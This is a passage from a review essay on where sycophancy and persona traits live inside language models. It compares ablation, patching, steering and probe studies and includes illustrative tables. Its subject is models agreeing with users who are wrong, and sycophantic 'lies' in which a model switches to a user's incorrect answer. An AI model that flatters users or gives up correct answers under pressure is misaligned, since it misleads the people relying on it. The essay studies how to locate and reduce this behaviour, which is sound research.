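Jain and colleagues also score heads for "specificity" by dividing the effect of zeroing a head by the effect of replacing its output with an average. A high ratio therefore means that the average does little damage compared with zeroing, but they take it to mean that the average can't stand in for the head. Either they inverted the definition in print or they misread the ratio. Which mistake they made matters for head 7 in layer 30. They call it the most sycophancy-specific head in their data, with ratios of 13 to 23, although it did not stand out on any of their six measures of attention patterns.

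The remaining argument for distribution is that the heads overlap. Two heads in layer 22 respond about equally to all three modes, and Jain and colleagues describe them as part of a general hub. But this overlap doesn't show that many heads are involved. Izawa and colleagues also found the same heads active across personas, and they took this as evidence for a small dedicated set.

### How to read joint ablations

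The direct argument for redundancy is that removing the top six heads together had an effect only 17% to 24% as large as the sum of their individual effects. Jain and colleagues conclude that the six heads compensate for each other almost entirely.

Backup heads should produce the opposite pattern, a joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects. In the earlier four-head example, removing P or Q alone had no effect, but removing both had a 60-point effect. A joint effect smaller than the sum suggests other arrangements. The invented figures below are percentage-point changes in a retraction rate, and the last column compares the size of the joint effect with the sum of the sizes of the single effects.

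| Arrangement of A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Joint effect ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | −20 | −10 | −30 | 1 |
| Backups for each other | −5 | −5 | −60 | 6 |
| In series (B needs A's output) | −60 | −60 | −60 | 0.5 |
| Opposing each other | −30 | +20 | −10 | 0.2 |

Removing two heads together can have less effect than the sum of removing each alone, even when the heads are not redundant. If they work in series, removing the second has no further effect once the first is gone. If they oppose each other, their effects partly cancel, so removing both has less effect than removing the stronger one alone. The confusion with redundancy may come from patching, where the rule is reversed. Inserting both of two backups adds little to inserting one, so in patching a joint effect below the sum does suggest redundancy.

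Jain and colleagues also tested pairs of heads for the warm mode. They call three pairs "strongly redundant", with joint effects between 0.16 and 0.28 times the sum of the single effects. In one of these pairs, head 9 in layer 22 has a single effect of about 0.0095 and head 5 in layer 18 has one of about 0.0065, calculated from the sums in the paper. Removing both has an effect of 0.004, so removing head 5 as well undid more than half of the damage from removing head 9 alone. In the other two pairs, the joint effect must also be smaller than the larger single effect, because it is less than half the sum. Opposing heads can produce this pattern, but a simple chain can't.

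KL adds a complication that could account for all the pairs, including the three that Jain and colleagues call synergistic, with ratios of 1.4 to 1.7. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change in the model's token scores. If removing heads 1 and 2 shifts the scores by δ₁ and δ₂, and the shifts simply add, then

KL₁ ≈ ½ Var(δ₁)

KL_both ≈ ½ Var(δ₁ + δ₂) = KL₁ + KL₂ + Cov(δ₁, δ₂)

where the variances and the covariance are weighted by the next-token probabilities. Two heads with identical shifts give a ratio of 2, unrelated shifts give 1, and opposite shifts of equal size give 0. Neither head needs to respond to the other's absence. All six pairs that Jain and colleagues report fall within the range that such simple addition allows. Their ratio therefore shows whether two heads push the output the same way, and can't by itself show that they cooperate or cover for each other.

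The best sign of backup heads in these data is the difference between removing six heads in the ingratiating mode, which gives a KL of 0.002, and removing ten, which gives 0.052. Jain and colleagues treat this comparison as less important. If the ten include the six, the four extra heads add more than twice the sum of their single effects. We'd expect this if the four had been compensating for the six, although the squared scale of KL could also produce it. Removing only those four would help distinguish the two explanations, as would measuring every effect in logit differences, which add when heads act independently.

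### Pruning and self-repair

Evidence that transformers can lose many of their heads with little effect predates the work on traits. Kadem and Zheng trace it to two papers from 2019. Michel, Levy and Neubig, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models and found that most made little difference to performance. Voita and colleagues gave each head in a machine translation model a switch that could be turned off during training, and added a penalty for switches left on. A small share of the heads was enough for nearly the same quality.

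These results fit the first view about as well as they fit redundancy, which they are often cited to support. A model may not need a head because another head duplicates its work, or because the head does nothing for the task at hand, like head S in the four-head example. A pruned model that still works is also running on few heads. Voita and colleagues' method changes the model as it prunes, so the surviving heads may now do work that the removed heads used to do.

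Later work studied self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a removed component. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer and found that a later layer partly made up for it. Rushing and Nanda found similar effects for single heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), though the repair was incomplete and varied a lot between texts.

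Rushing and Nanda traced part of this repair to the last normalisation step, which involves no spare heads. This step rescales the stream before the model scores the next token. Suppose the stream is (4, 3), which has length 5, and a larger first number raises the right answer's score. Dividing by the length turns the 4 into 0.8. If we remove a head that had written (1, 0), the stream becomes (3, 3), its length drops to 4.24, and the first number comes out at 0.71. With the old length it would have been 0.6. The smaller divisor makes up for about half the loss, even though no other component has changed what it writes.

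Kadem and Zheng also note that some backup heads become active only after another head is removed. A trait could therefore depend on a few heads in ordinary use and still survive their removal. Removal experiments alone can't distinguish this from a trait that many heads always share. One would also have to measure what each head contributes in the intact model.

### Five induction heads and their neighbours

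*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) tested how much of a capability a short list of heads can miss. It used induction, which researchers understand much better than sycophancy. Induction is copying from context. If "Ms Okafor" appeared earlier and the text has just reached "Ms" again, the model predicts "Okafor". Wang measured induction with 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model can't guess random tokens the first time, so its improvement on the repeat measures copying.

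Wang first used the weights alone to calculate how well each head's output directions match the directions that later heads read from. Heads with strong links form communities, and one community in each model contains all or most of the five heads that behave most like induction heads. Wang then replaced the outputs of different sets of heads with their averages. The table shows the percentage of the model's improvement from the first pass to the repeat that this removed. Values above 100 mean the model did worse on the repeat than on the first pass.

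| Model | Heads in the community | Five induction heads | Rest of the community | Whole community | Random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 |

The GPT-Neo result is weak evidence, because removing random heads did almost as much damage. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five heads that look most like induction heads eliminates only 4.7% of the improvement, so the other 42 produce nearly all of it without them. Keeping those five and removing the other 42 leaves only a quarter of the improvement. A researcher who ranked heads by how well they fit the description of an induction head, and stopped at five, would have a plausible list that explained little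 of the effect.

The models should be compared with caution, since five heads are 3.5% of GPT-2 small but 0.7% of GPT-2 large. A larger set of heads might work as well in the large model as five do in the small one. Still, a community of 184 heads is far more than a few.

Wang attributes the gap between the five heads and the community to redundancy. This looks right for GPT-2 medium, where removing the five lowers the score by 4.7 points in the intact model but by 18 points once the other 42 heads are gone, as expected if the 42 were acting as backups. In GPT-2 small, the drop from removing the five instead shrinks from 60.8 points to about 22 once the rest of the community is gone. This is the pattern expected of heads that work in series, as induction is known to do. An earlier head records which token came before each token, and the induction heads use that record to find the match. In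 GPT-2 small the main recording head is in the rest of the community, so removing the rest also cuts the five off from its record. Wang also divided this community into smaller groups and reports that removing all of it did far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each group separately, so it may contain backups as well as a chain.

The same study has an example of a behaviour that involves many heads but few directions. Wang removed two directions from the stream at every layer, which eliminated 82% to 96% of the improvement in six models. The result is not entirely clean, because prediction of ordinary text also got worse. In GPT-2 small the loss rose by 1.6 nats, which means the probability of the right next token fell on average by a factor of about five. In the three Pythia models it rose by 8 to 10 nats, which left them hardly able to predict anything. Still, at least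 in GPT-2, the two directions mattered more to copying than the five most obvious heads did.

### Sharing a load or standing in

Models that solve the same task can also differ in how concentrated the behaviour is. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour it is "here" or what colour a strawberry "usually" is. The second question requires the model to set aside the image and answer from memory. The researchers kept only the cases where a model got both answers right, and used patching to find the heads that promote one answer over the other.

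Their main result supports the first view. Zeroing the 8 to 24 heads that promote the requested answer switched 68% to 96% of answers from memory to the colour in the image, while answers to the "here" question changed in no more than 7.5% of cases. This effect is the real evidence for sparsity. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads made the list, but that share means little by itself, because the list consists of heads more than two standard deviations from the average, and about 4.6% of a normal distribution lies that far out.

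Within the list, the models differ a great deal. The table shows the percentage of memory-based answers that switched.

| Model | Heads removed together | Switched by removing all | Switched by removing the best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4 | 9.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9 | 58.7 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7 | 18.1 |

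In PaliGemma 3B, one head accounts for more than half of the effect. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing all 21 heads switched some answers, but for 85.5% of these, removing any one head alone was not enough. Lietzow and colleagues call this redundancy and say its extent depends on the architecture.

Removing one head can leave the answer unchanged even if no other head compensates for the loss, because the answer switches only when the wrong colour's score overtakes the right one's. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and each of five heads independently contributes 1 point to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 2 and the same answer, while removing four reverses the answer. Lietzow and colleagues found that single removals did reduce the lead, by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the heads were contributing. To detect backups, one would check whether a head's effect on the lead grows once the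 others are removed.

The rows also differ in model size, not only in architecture. In both families tested at two sizes, the larger model depends less on its best head. The share of answers that this head switches falls from 41.1% to 9.4% in Qwen-VL and from 58.7% to 18.1% in PaliGemma. The larger models also have more heads (784 against 576 in Qwen-VL and 672 against 208 in PaliGemma), so each head is a smaller part of the whole. Two pairs of models can't establish a trend, and the task is not a social one. But the clearest reports of a few heads controlling sycophancy or persona come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Izawa and colleagues' results were less concentrated in the two larger models they tried.

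## A third view: the same few heads across tasks, no longer indispensable in large models

Pandey compares the widest range of model sizes, using twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The paper is a single-author preprint from April 2026, which the machine-learning conference ICML now lists on its website. Pandey argues that in several tasks the same small set of heads signals that a statement is wrong, and that models with 70 billion parameters no longer depend on this set.

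### The same heads on two lists

In the sycophancy task, a user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In a second task, the model is asked whether a bare statement is true or false. Pandey calls this factual lying, although the task only contrasts false statements with true ones and involves no lying. In a third task, instructed lying, the model is told to assert a wrong answer.

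For each task, Pandey ranked the model's heads by write norm and kept the top √N, where N is the total number of heads. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list has 15 after rounding up. Two unrelated lists would share 15²/208, or about 1.08 heads, on average. The lists for sycophancy and false statements share 13, about 12 times as many.

| Model | Heads | Length of each list | Shared | Share of list |
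|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 | 74% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 26 | 16 | 62% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,472 | 39 | 26 | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 | 67% |

These rows include the lowest and highest shares among the twelve models. The share doesn't rise or fall steadily with size.

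The overlap remains far above chance for lists of 5 to 50 heads, and also when chance is estimated by shuffling heads only within their layers. In both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B, a second set of trivia questions gave almost the same head rankings as the first, with correlations of about 0.99.

But part of the overlap has little to do with factual error. In Llama-3.1-8B, Pandey used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The top 100 features for sycophancy and the top 100 for false statements had 41 in common. A list for positive and negative film reviews also shared 24 features with the sycophancy list and 32 with the false-statement list. Pandey accepts that the signal concerns evaluation in general, with an emphasis on factual correctness.

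Ranking heads by patching instead of write norm also shrinks the overlap in one model. With lists of 15, sycophancy and false statements share 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Those 3 are unlikely to be a coincidence, since the overlap expected by chance is 0.22 heads (15²/1,024). The paper calls Llama's overlap 2.8 times chance, but it is nearly 14 times. Pandey did not patch heads one at a time in any larger model, so we don't know whether the overlaps at 70 billion parameters would stay high under this ranking.

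### What happens when the heads are silent

Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised the model's rate of agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge.

Path patching suggests that the tasks also rely on the same connections between heads. Pandey scored each connection separately for sycophancy, false statements and instructed lying, then correlated the scores. The correlations were above 0.97 in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.988 and 0.995 in Phi-4, which has a different architecture. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated yes-or-no task would help show how much of this overlap is specific to falsehood.

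Silencing the heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement by 53 percentage points, so the heads normally reduce it. This fits the idea that they carry a signal that the user is wrong, and that the model agrees with the user when the signal is removed. It fits less well with Pandey's conclusion that the heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it, since silencing them should then have reduced agreement.

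The direction of the effect varies between models. The table shows how much zeroing the shared heads changes the logit difference, where positive numbers mean a shift towards agreement. The control heads have output matrices of the same size.

| Model | Shared heads | Zeroing shared heads | Zeroing control heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
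| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 |

Qwen3-8B initially agreed with users every time they were wrong, and zeroing its shared heads cut that rate by 61 percentage points. Pandey suggests that whether zeroing raises or lowers the rate depends on how a model's tendencies are balanced beforehand.

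Zeroing may also remove more than the signal. Suppose a head pushes towards "no" with strength 5 when the user is wrong and 4 when the user is right. Only the difference of 1 carries information about the error, but zeroing removes all 5. In another model, the head might push towards "yes" with strength 4 when the user is wrong and 5 when the user is right. It carries the same information, but zeroing it shifts the answer towards "no" instead of "yes". It would help to test the models with the heads zeroed when the user is right, because a model that has only become more likely to say "yes" should agree more often then too, unless it already always agrees.

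### Detecting an error or preparing to say no

In both tasks, a false claim calls for a negative reply. The right reply is "no" when a user proposes a wrong answer and asks "Am I correct?", and "false" when the model is given a false statement. Pandey records activations at the last token before the reply, where the model may already be preparing it. In Gemma-2-2B, one end of the shared direction raises the scores of words such as "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other end raises "yup" and "agreed". The heads may therefore carry a tendency towards a negative reply rather than a judgement that the statement is false.

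Qwen3-8B counts against the simplest version of this idea. It answers "yes" to every user, but the same heads still stand out for wrong users and false statements. The heads could still be pushing towards "no" while stronger influences outweigh them. Changing the question to "Am I wrong?" would test whether the heads signal error or a negative reply. The correct reply to a user with a wrong answer would then be "yes", so a signal for error should keep its direction, while a signal for a negative reply should reverse.

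The heads probably copy information about whether a statement is false, rather than computing it. In Gemma-2-2B, the top shared heads attend to much the same tokens whether the user is right or wrong, mainly punctuation and template words. Pandey infers that earlier layers have already computed the information about correctness and that it is present in the values the heads copy. The heads for persona may also pass on information computed earlier.

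A small set of heads can have a large influence on deference, but MLPs also affect the answer by routes that bypass these heads. In Qwen2.5-72B, Pandey removed the MLPs in 16 layers, one at a time. Fourteen of the removals changed how much the shared heads wrote along the sycophancy direction. But removing the MLP in layer 78 moved the logit difference by 4.7 with only a modest change in the heads' output, and across the 16 layers, changes in the heads' output were not reliably correlated with changes in the logit difference (p = 0.43).

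### Brakes and accelerators

Genadi and colleagues lowered sycophancy by steering heads, whereas silencing heads in Gemma-2-2B raised it. These results are compatible. Steering can lower sycophancy by strengthening heads that counter it or by weakening heads that promote it, so its success doesn't show which kind of head was steered. Removing a head does show this, because sycophancy rises if the head counters it and falls if the head promotes it. Removing the ten heads chosen by *CAUSM* made Llama-2-7B-Chat more truthful under pressure, as we'd expect if they promoted sycophancy. Removing the heads that Genadi and colleagues steered in Gemma-3-4B would show which kind they found.

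The conversations also differ. In Genadi and colleagues' conversations, the user objects to an answer the model has already given, while in Pandey's, the user names a candidate answer before the model has responded. Heads that matter in one setting may have little effect in the other.

Pandey attributes the limited overlap that Genadi and colleagues found between sycophancy and truthfulness to differences in prompt format, and says the newer study avoids this by using identical templates for both tasks. The paper's templates are matched within each task but differ between tasks, since one has a user asking "Am I correct?" and the other asks for "true or false". The two studies also look for different contrasts, which could explain their different results without a problem with format.

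### Why removal fails at 70 billion parameters

Replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages changed sycophancy by more than chance would explain in all three sizes of Gemma-2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, but not in the two Llama models with 70 billion. The table compares insertion and removal in the three models for which Pandey reports both on the same scale. The percentages are apparently shares of the gap between conversations where the user is right and those where the user is wrong.

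| Model | Restored by inserting shared heads | Restored by inserting random heads | Lost by averaging shared heads | Lost by averaging random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1 | 0.7 | −5.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2 | −3.4 | −20.1 | −3.4 |

Pandey attributes this to greater redundancy in large models. The 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B are about 1.1% of its heads, and other pathways may supply the same information when those heads are removed. As evidence for such backup pathways, Pandey cites *The Hydra Effect*, which reports that measures of what a component writes can differ from measures of the damage caused by removing it. Insertion and removal would then give different results, as they do here.

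A second experiment also found a difference between small and large models, but it doesn't show that many heads share the work in the large one. Pandey applied the unembedding to the stream after each layer (the logit lens) to see which answer the model favoured at that depth. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between trials where the model resisted and trials where it gave in peaked before the last layer and then narrowed, as if later layers had overridden earlier ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest at the last layer. The smaller models therefore have a distinct late step that the large one lacks, but a few heads could also produce a gap that keeps growing.

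There are several other possible explanations for the failed removals:

- **Model family.** Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base weights, so they are close to being one case. Pandey did not run the mean-ablation test on a small Llama model, and the next largest model tested, Gemma-2-27B, passed. The difference could be between Llama and Gemma.
- **Share of heads removed.** The shared set is 6.3% of the heads in Gemma-2-2B and 1.1% in Llama-3.1-70B. A list of the same proportion in the larger model would have about 320 heads. But the set is only 1.8% of Gemma-2-27B, where removal still worked.
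- **Precision.** Averaging out the heads in Llama-3.1-70B changed the sycophancy rate by 3.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −10 to +17. That range includes the 10.5-point rise from removing the sycophancy direction, which Pandey counts as a success.
- **Type of removal.** In Llama-3.3-70B, zeroing the shared heads moved the logit difference by 4.60, or 27 times as much as zeroing the control heads. The model is far from indifferent to losing them. Averaging may leave enough of their output in place to keep most answers the same.

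Pandey attributes the small change in Llama-3.3-70B to its low starting rate of 3.5%, which leaves little room for a fall. But the expected change was a rise, and removing the direction did raise the rate by 27 points. The rate could still stay low despite a moderate push towards agreement if most answers were far from switching.

The negative figures in the table are harder to reconcile with redundancy. If heads acted independently, averaging them out would lose about as much of the gap as inserting them restores. Backups would reduce that loss towards zero. In Llama-3.3-70B the figure is −20.1%, which apparently means that removing the heads widened the gap. The paper gives a p-value of 1.0, which makes sense for a change this large only if the test was one-sided, for a loss. So the result doesn't match the prediction, but that doesn't mean removing the heads had no effect.

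*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports backups across model families and sizes, including in a much smaller model with one billion parameters. If the heads become less necessary as models grow, the cause would have to be stronger or more complete repair, which no one has measured for sycophancy. The direct test would be to remove the same proportion of heads from several sizes of one model family and check whether the remaining heads' outputs change.

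### Retraining without losing the heads

Meta gave Llama-3.3-70B new post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on plain text into an assistant. Pandey treats this model and the earlier version as a natural experiment, on the grounds that they differ only in post-training. Agreement with wrong users fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the sycophancy and false-statement lists still shared 51 of 72 heads, compared with 57 before. Removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. Pandey concludes that the new training masked a sycophancy circuit without removing it.

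The same numbers allow a more favourable reading. With the direction removed, the older model agrees with wrong users about 49.5% of the time and the newer one about 30.5%, a gap of 19 points. With the direction intact, the gap is 35.5 points. If the direction carries a warning, the newer model seems to use it better, and some of the improvement comes from elsewhere. On this reading, the surviving heads are part of the reason the newer model agrees with wrong users less often.

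Pandey also trained two smaller models with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. The preferred replies corrected users who were wrong and agreed with those who were right. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on the sycophancy task still detected false statements about as well as before. We'd expect this, because a model needs some information about who is right to treat right and wrong users differently.

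The shared heads appear before post-training too. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 7 of 15 heads are on both lists. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo) reports a similar result for pressure from other AI agents. Base models in four families gave up correct answers in the same pattern as their assistant versions. Post-training does not always reduce the behaviour. Zephyr, a retrained version of Mistral-7B, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original, although the agreement between the two tasks' head rankings hardly changed.

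### Do sycophancy and lying share a direction?

Two tasks can use the same heads and still produce different signals, so Pandey compared each of the top 20 heads' output for sycophancy with its output for false statements. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 across six models, and in most of them at least one head's two outputs pointed in opposing directions.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found much less in common. They trained probes on the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B to separate true statements from false ones about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one type worked well on the others but barely worked on sycophantic lies. To collect these lies, they asked the model a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again after a user claiming a PhD or similar expertise had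 named an answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer.

Ying and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. In the main comparison, the probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where guessing would score 0.5. In another comparison, without the ethics statements, probes scored 0.62 in the assistant model and 0.74 in its base version. The researchers infer that post-training moves sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods.

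Pandey trained probes on the sycophancy task and tested them on false statements, where they scored between 0.83 and 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. To explain the difference, Pandey argues that probes trained on the full stream pick up details of their own task, while the difference between average activations isolates what tasks share. But the paper's appendix describes the probe that scored 0.83 as an ordinary logistic classifier on the full stream, which should have failed if that explanation were right.

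The two studies may label different things. Pandey's sycophancy probe is trained to detect whether the user is wrong, regardless of the model's reply, so both of its tasks involve recognising a false claim. Ying and colleagues study replies in which the model has given in to the user. The depth of the layers may also matter. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey's probe scored 0.67 at layer 14 and 0.83 at layer 22 of 26, which is close to the output, where both tasks call for a negative reply. Ying and colleagues used layer 33 of 80. The users' claimed expertise is a less likely explanation, because *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found in two smaller models that a stated opinion triggers sycophancy whatever expertise the user claims.

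A shared direction can exist even when transfer is poor. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their tasks together, it worked well on every task, including sycophantic lies. They propose that models contain some directions that track truth in general and others that track it only in particular settings. But finding a general direction doesn't show that the model uses it. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the general direction slightly weakened the preference for correct answers, while steering along most of the specialised directions slightly strengthened it.

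They also show that ordinary cosine similarity can mislead. It counts every dimension equally, although activations vary much more along some than others. Their alternative weights each dimension by the covariance Σ of the data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The probe directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, the cosine weighted by variance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, and the two probes would give similar answers on those activations. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

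Pandey's opinion task uses contested claims with no factual answer, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza. In Gemma-2-2B, four heads are on all three top-15 lists, compared with 15³/208², or 0.08, expected by chance. But the opinion direction has an ordinary cosine of less than 0.14 with the direction for factual correctness in every model tested. Pandey concludes that opinions use the same head positions but an orthogonal direction, so the heads can't carry only information about truth. Zeroing the heads changed agreement with opinions only slightly, and in opposite directions in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B. The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore much weaker for opinions than for false statements.

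*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) suggests that the separation between factual and opinion sycophancy depends on the model. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual sycophancy scored 0.91 on opinion sycophancy, close to the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinion sycophancy itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding scores were 0.61 and 0.92. The Gemma result would be surprising if the two directions were generally nearly orthogonal, although differences in prompts or the limits of ordinary cosine could explain it.

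### Two verdicts on Gemma-2-9B

Jain and colleagues concluded that sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B is distributed, mainly because removing the top ten heads did little compared with zeroing a layer. Pandey found a small set of heads that mattered in the same model. Replacing the outputs of the 16 shared heads with their averages, patching those heads and removing the sycophancy direction all had effects beyond chance.

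The results disagree partly because they rest on different measures. Pandey measures whether the balance between agreeing and disagreeing shifts, while Jain and colleagues use KL divergence, which counts any change in the output. Removing their ten heads gave a KL of up to 0.07. If a reply could only be "yes" or "no", raising the probability of "yes" from 10% to 25% would also give a KL of 0.07. A KL that looks tiny next to the effect of zeroing a layer can therefore accompany a large change in sycophancy.

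The two studies also searched different heads. If Pandey's 16 heads were spread evenly over the model, only two or three would be among the 96 that Jain and colleagues tested. The behaviours differ too. Playing a charming or anxious person in a social situation need not involve a false statement, so a signal that the user is wrong might matter a great deal when someone misremembers a capital city but hardly at all when a manager wants praise.

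Pandey's most striking evidence of concentration in this model is also hard to interpret. With all attention heads removed, restoring a single head brought back at least 80% of the original sycophancy rate, which was only 10%. But a model without working attention can't process the question, and restoring one head doesn't fix that, so its agreement may reflect little more than a tendency to say yes. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two heads after removing them all raised agreement to 58%, but removing 13 heads from the intact model also raised it. These results make more sense as shifts in a general tendency to agree than as the recovery of one mechanism.

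One experiment on Gemma-2-9B could settle most of this. It would rank all 672 heads separately on wrong answers and on social situations, then remove the top 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 from each list, with controls matched for layer and output size. It would measure the logit difference and the sycophancy of full replies, and include cases where the user is right. The social situations should cover several kinds of pressure, because Jain and colleagues found that flattery produced the most sycophancy and moral appeals the least.

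If removing the top 16 heads changed both behaviours and removing more heads added little, that would strongly support Pandey's view. If removing the top 16 changed answers about facts but not behaviour in social situations, each study could be right about the behaviour it measured. Removing groups of heads separately and then together would test for redundancy.

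## Whether the best place to steer is where the trait is computed

Much of the evidence that traits are located in a few heads comes from steering. Researchers steer some heads, see the trait change, and infer that the trait is located there. Genadi and colleagues rely on this inference for sycophancy, since they never removed the heads they found. Izawa and colleagues did remove heads, but they chose their layers partly by how well steering worked there. These results are strong evidence about location only if a trait is easiest to steer where the model computes it. Otherwise, people can use them to control a model but learn little from them about how it works.

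### What a push can identify

It is reasonable to expect steering to work best where the trait is computed. Deep in the network, the residual stream holds everything that differs between a humorous reply and a neutral one, including vocabulary and length, so a direction estimated there mixes the trait with other differences. Near the source, fewer components have added such differences, so the direction should isolate the trait better and a smaller intervention should be enough. Later layers also receive the signal at its usual depth, so they should respond to it normally. Steering at the source should therefore do less damage, and Izawa and colleagues' results for humour fit this prediction.

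The best place to steer may not be where the trait is computed, because later layers respond to whatever is in the stream, regardless of which component put it there. Suppose that in a model with 24 layers, heads in layer 10 write 1 along an objection direction when the user objects. MLPs in layers 14 and 18 each add 2 points to the score for retracting if the value along that direction is at least 1. In a calm conversation, we add 1 along the direction after some layer. In a conversation with an objection, we remove the direction after that same layer.

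| Intervention after layer | Effect of adding the direction | Effect of removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4 | 0 |
| 10 | +4 | −4 |
| 12 | +4 | −4 |
| 16 | +2 | −2 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Steering works equally well after layers 4, 10 and 12, although the model computes nothing about objections in layer 4. It stops working after layer 18 because no later component uses the direction. The steering results therefore show where the direction is used. Only the removal results change at layer 10, where the signal enters the residual stream.

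In a real network, later layers also respond to an added steering vector. They may distort a vector added early, while a vector added late can't affect the components in earlier layers that would have used it. Steering can therefore work best at one layer even if nothing special happens in that layer.

The size of the push can also bias the comparison. When Izawa and colleagues compared layers, they pushed each attention block by a fixed multiple of its own trait vector, so blocks that normally write a larger persona difference got a larger push. They scaled the pushes the same way in their test of single heads. The blocks and heads with the largest contributions would therefore be expected to steer best, as they did. An independent check would give every site a push of the same length, or the largest push it can take before the text deteriorates.

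### Editing facts in the wrong layer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) addressed a similar question earlier about factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they tested whether the best layer for changing a fact is the one where the fact seems to be stored. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it could state correctly.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of patching. They added random noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which lowered the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They then restored the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at a time. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this recovered.

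The facts were edited with ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Each edit's score is the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase.

If facts are easiest to edit where they are stored, layers with large tracing effects should have high edit scores. At layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

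These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, and most of what the choice of layer explains must come from failed edits in the last layer. The choice of layer explained less when they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. They got similar results with another data set, with GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

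Their explanation is that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. They still think tracing shows where the model carries a fact, while editing shows where one can change it. If these are different questions, they reason, a successful edit adds no evidence for a claim about where the fact is located.

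This bears on studies that rank heads and then confirm the ranking by steering. The analogy has limits, because ROME changes weights permanently while steering changes activations as the model writes, and because a single fact is a narrower target than a persona. Their design would still carry over well to personas. One could check whether the heads whose removal weakens each persona most are also the heads that steer it best. Izawa and colleagues' six personas would be a good place to start, because the strongest of their three heads varies by persona.

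### Other places that control the same traits

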